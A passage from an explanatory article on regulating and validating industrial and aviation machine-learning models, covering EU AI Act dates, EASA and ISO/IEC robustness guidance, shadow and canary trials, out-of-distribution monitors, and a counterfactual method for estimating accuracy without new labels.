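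Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation also revised the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many industrial models are high-risk. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to a recital, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control do not fulfil a safety function. A model that stops a press when it detects a hand is therefore a safety component, while one that checks decorative trim for scratches almost certainly isn't.

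| Model | How the requirements apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system in critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety component of a lift or medical device | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component of machinery | Through additions to the machinery regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Safety component in aviation | The EU must consider them when it writes aviation rules | No single date |

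According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the new machinery route keeps the protection but moves it elsewhere. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect a further delay, because the dates do not depend on when the technical standards appear. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

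In response to the AI Act, EASA has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). A second proposal will connect them to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal alongside a "Proposed Issue 03" of its concept paper, so the guidance was evidently still changing. According to the MLEAP Consortium, this guidance adapts the usual development process for aircraft software by adding steps for managing data and training, followed by independent verification of both. The objectives cover complete and representative data, performance on unseen data, and stability under disturbances. Numerical targets depend on the application. The consortium's test cases used 95% accuracy for detecting aircraft damage and a 10% word error rate for transcribing air traffic control.

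ED-324/ARP6983 is a joint guideline from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE on developing aircraft equipment that contains machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft that August. Slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables gives 31 December 2026. The guideline does not seem to have been published by early December 2026.

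ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 is a technical report from 2021, and Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, dated 8 December 2025. The draft requires a team to set and justify its limits before the assessment, then test disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations. It gives no values for the limits, and a team that sets none at the start may choose them later in light of the model's baseline performance. This makes it easy to pick a limit the model already meets.

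One of the draft's methods limits only how much performance drops. Like degradation, this limit can favour an inaccurate model, so a plant should also limit the error under the disturbance.

The draft refers to the ISO/IEC 5259 series for guidance on data. Part 2, published in 2024, defines measures for properties such as completeness and representativeness but leaves the target values to the user.

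### Trial operation

Before a trial, the team should test the version of the model that will be deployed. Converting a network for a small processor usually rounds its numbers, and the ISO/IEC draft recommends repeating the robustness tests afterwards. Scholz and colleagues allowed the conversion to add an error of up to 1°, or about 0.017 in the sine and cosine that their network outputs. More than 95% of the measured differences were within 0.005, so the conversion usually added much less error than they allowed. They used undisturbed inputs for this check and advise keeping some margin for noise and other disturbances.

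In a shadow trial, the model processes live data while the existing process still makes every decision. This tests the real camera, data path and mix of products without letting the model's errors reach a customer. At a defect rate of 1.4%, the plant has to inspect about 214,000 welds to see 2,995 bad ones. At 10,000 welds a day, that takes three weeks. If the plant needs that many bad welds in each of twelve equally common conditions, the trial takes more than eight months.

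The existing process may also be wrong. If staff check only the parts on which the inspector and the model disagree, they will never find a defect that both missed. An expert should therefore also examine a random sample of the parts that both passed. A trial tests the model only under the conditions that occur during it, so a trial in June is poor evidence of how the model will perform in low winter sun.

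A shadow trial can't show how people respond to the model, because the model's output isn't used. Once it is used, operators may start to approve whatever the model suggests. The next step is therefore a canary release, in which the model controls a small share of production and staff can quickly return to the old process. If the model influences a furnace or a robot, the canary release is also the first test of feedback between the model and the equipment, which recorded data don't capture.

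### Monitoring inputs and handing over

Even a well-tested model will sometimes receive inputs from outside its operational design domain. A monitor can detect some of them and pass the decision to a person or a simpler system.

In an invented example, a production line makes 10,000 parts a day, 1% of them outside the ODD. The model is wrong on 0.05% of the parts inside the ODD and 20% of those outside, so it makes about 25 errors a day. A monitor catches 90% of the outside parts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which sends 585 parts a day to an inspector. An inspector who is wrong on 1% of these makes about 6 errors, and the model makes about 7 on the remaining parts. This cuts total errors by about half, but the plant has to pay for 585 inspections a day, and only 90 of the inspected parts are outside the ODD.

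The result depends on the detector, which needs its own tests and limit. Scholz and colleagues compared four detectors that measure how far an input lies from the training data or how common similar inputs are in it. A simplified distance measure did best on gain errors and noise, Mahalanobis distance on time shifts, and a histogram method on constant offsets. None of the detectors fully met the requirements for those disturbances.

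All four also failed to detect missing and stuck readings. Scholz and colleagues consider this acceptable because the network is robust to such readings. They base this on the test that altered only 1% of the data, so a longer outage could cause network errors that the monitor doesn't detect.

The recommended protection has several layers. One checks the model's inputs, another compares its outputs with expected behaviour and can switch to a backup controller, and a third keeps the whole vehicle within the conditions for which it was validated. The backup must also take over in time. A rotor at 6,000 revolutions per minute turns 36° in a millisecond, so if the estimate of its angle freezes, the error passes 3° in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Only another automatic system can respond that quickly, but an inspector can check a doubtful weld later.

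### Estimating current performance without new labels

A monitor can show that the inputs have changed, but not how much accuracy the model has lost. Measuring that directly needs new labels, which may take weeks. Leest and colleagues published a method called Counterfactual Model Testing in October 2026 that estimates it from old labels. The method treats a change in the cases themselves separately from a fault in the data:

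1. Take labelled reference data from a period when the model's performance was known.
2. Use records from the data pipeline to identify current faults, such as missing readings or an outdated table.
3. Reproduce those faults in the reference data, and process the damaged values as the live software does.
4. Reweight the reference examples to match the current mix of cases, using only data that the faults have not affected.
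5. Run the model on the result and score it against the old labels.
6. Repeat with one fault removed. The difference estimates the gain from repairing it.

Suppose a plant used to make 80% thin sheets and 20% thick ones, and now makes equal numbers. Its temperature reading is also missing for 30% of sheets. Tests on the old data give these accuracies:

| Sheet | Reading present | Reading missing |
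|---|---|---|
| Thin | 98% | 95% |
| Thick | 90% | 70% |

The model's accuracy was 96.4% before the changes. It is now 97.1% on thin sheets and 84% on thick ones, or 90.6% overall. Repairing the sensor would raise overall accuracy to 94%, a gain of about 3.5 points. Estimated on the old mix of sheets, the gain would have been only 1.9 points, and the plant might have postponed the repair.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and on records of subscriptions, trips and loans, with real changes in the cases as well as simulated faults. The table shows the average error of the estimated F1 score in points out of 100. Optimal transport is the earlier method that assumes all changes are data faults.

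| Data and fault | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Counterfactual testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve datasets, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Twelve datasets, altered calculations | 4.5 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Subscriptions, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Subscriptions, outdated values | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 8.5 |
| Loans, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

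The method was usually the best of the four, though on the loan data, assuming no change was slightly better. Accounting for the current mix of cases also made estimates of the gain from repairs more accurate. For missing subscription data, for example, it reduced the average error from 2.4 to 1.6 points. An error of 7 or 8 points is still far too large to check a limit of 0.1%. The estimates are more useful for deciding which fault to repair first.

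A twelve-week simulation with five faults shows both uses. In week 6, a failed link to customer profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a payment table would have helped most. But in week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance when the share of customers who left nearly doubled. Real labels would have revealed the fall, but only after 37 days.

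In the main experiments, Leest and colleagues also specified which faults were present. In a later test with four simultaneous faults, errors were larger when some faults remained unidentified, but the method still beat importance weighting on average when only one was identified. The method could miss a drifting thermometer, which may leave no trace in the pipeline's records. All the experiments used tabular data, so the method remains untested on factory sensor data and images.

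### Process evidence or measured performance

Engineers and regulators disagree about how much approval should depend on evidence of a careful process, including data coverage, and how much on measured performance in use. The best argument for process evidence is that some failures are too rare to measure. Aviation's usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or a century for 10,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. Performance data from use also apply only to the version that produced them, and someone has to bear the risk while the data are collected.

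However, a complete dataset and tidy documents do not show that a model works. Coverage predicts accuracy poorly, and three warehouse detectors with nearly equal laboratory scores had very different false alarm rates on site. Even the process evidence is hard to assess. The MLEAP Consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them. Supporters of field evidence can also point out that changes in input data are weakly linked to losses in performance, which Leest and colleagues cite as a reason for their method.

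The two kinds of evidence can work together. Hawkins and colleagues require verification results as well as assurance about data and training, and the ISO/IEC draft requires regular checks of data from actual use against the original limits. The dispute is mainly about which kind should prevail when they conflict. If a plant can measure a weld-inspection model's error rate in a few weeks, a bad trial should outweigh any amount of process evidence, but a good trial should not excuse a coverage gap, because it provides little evidence about conditions that did not occur. When even one failure would be unacceptable, approval has to rest mostly on process, proofs and a fallback that works without the model, even though this evidence is less direct.
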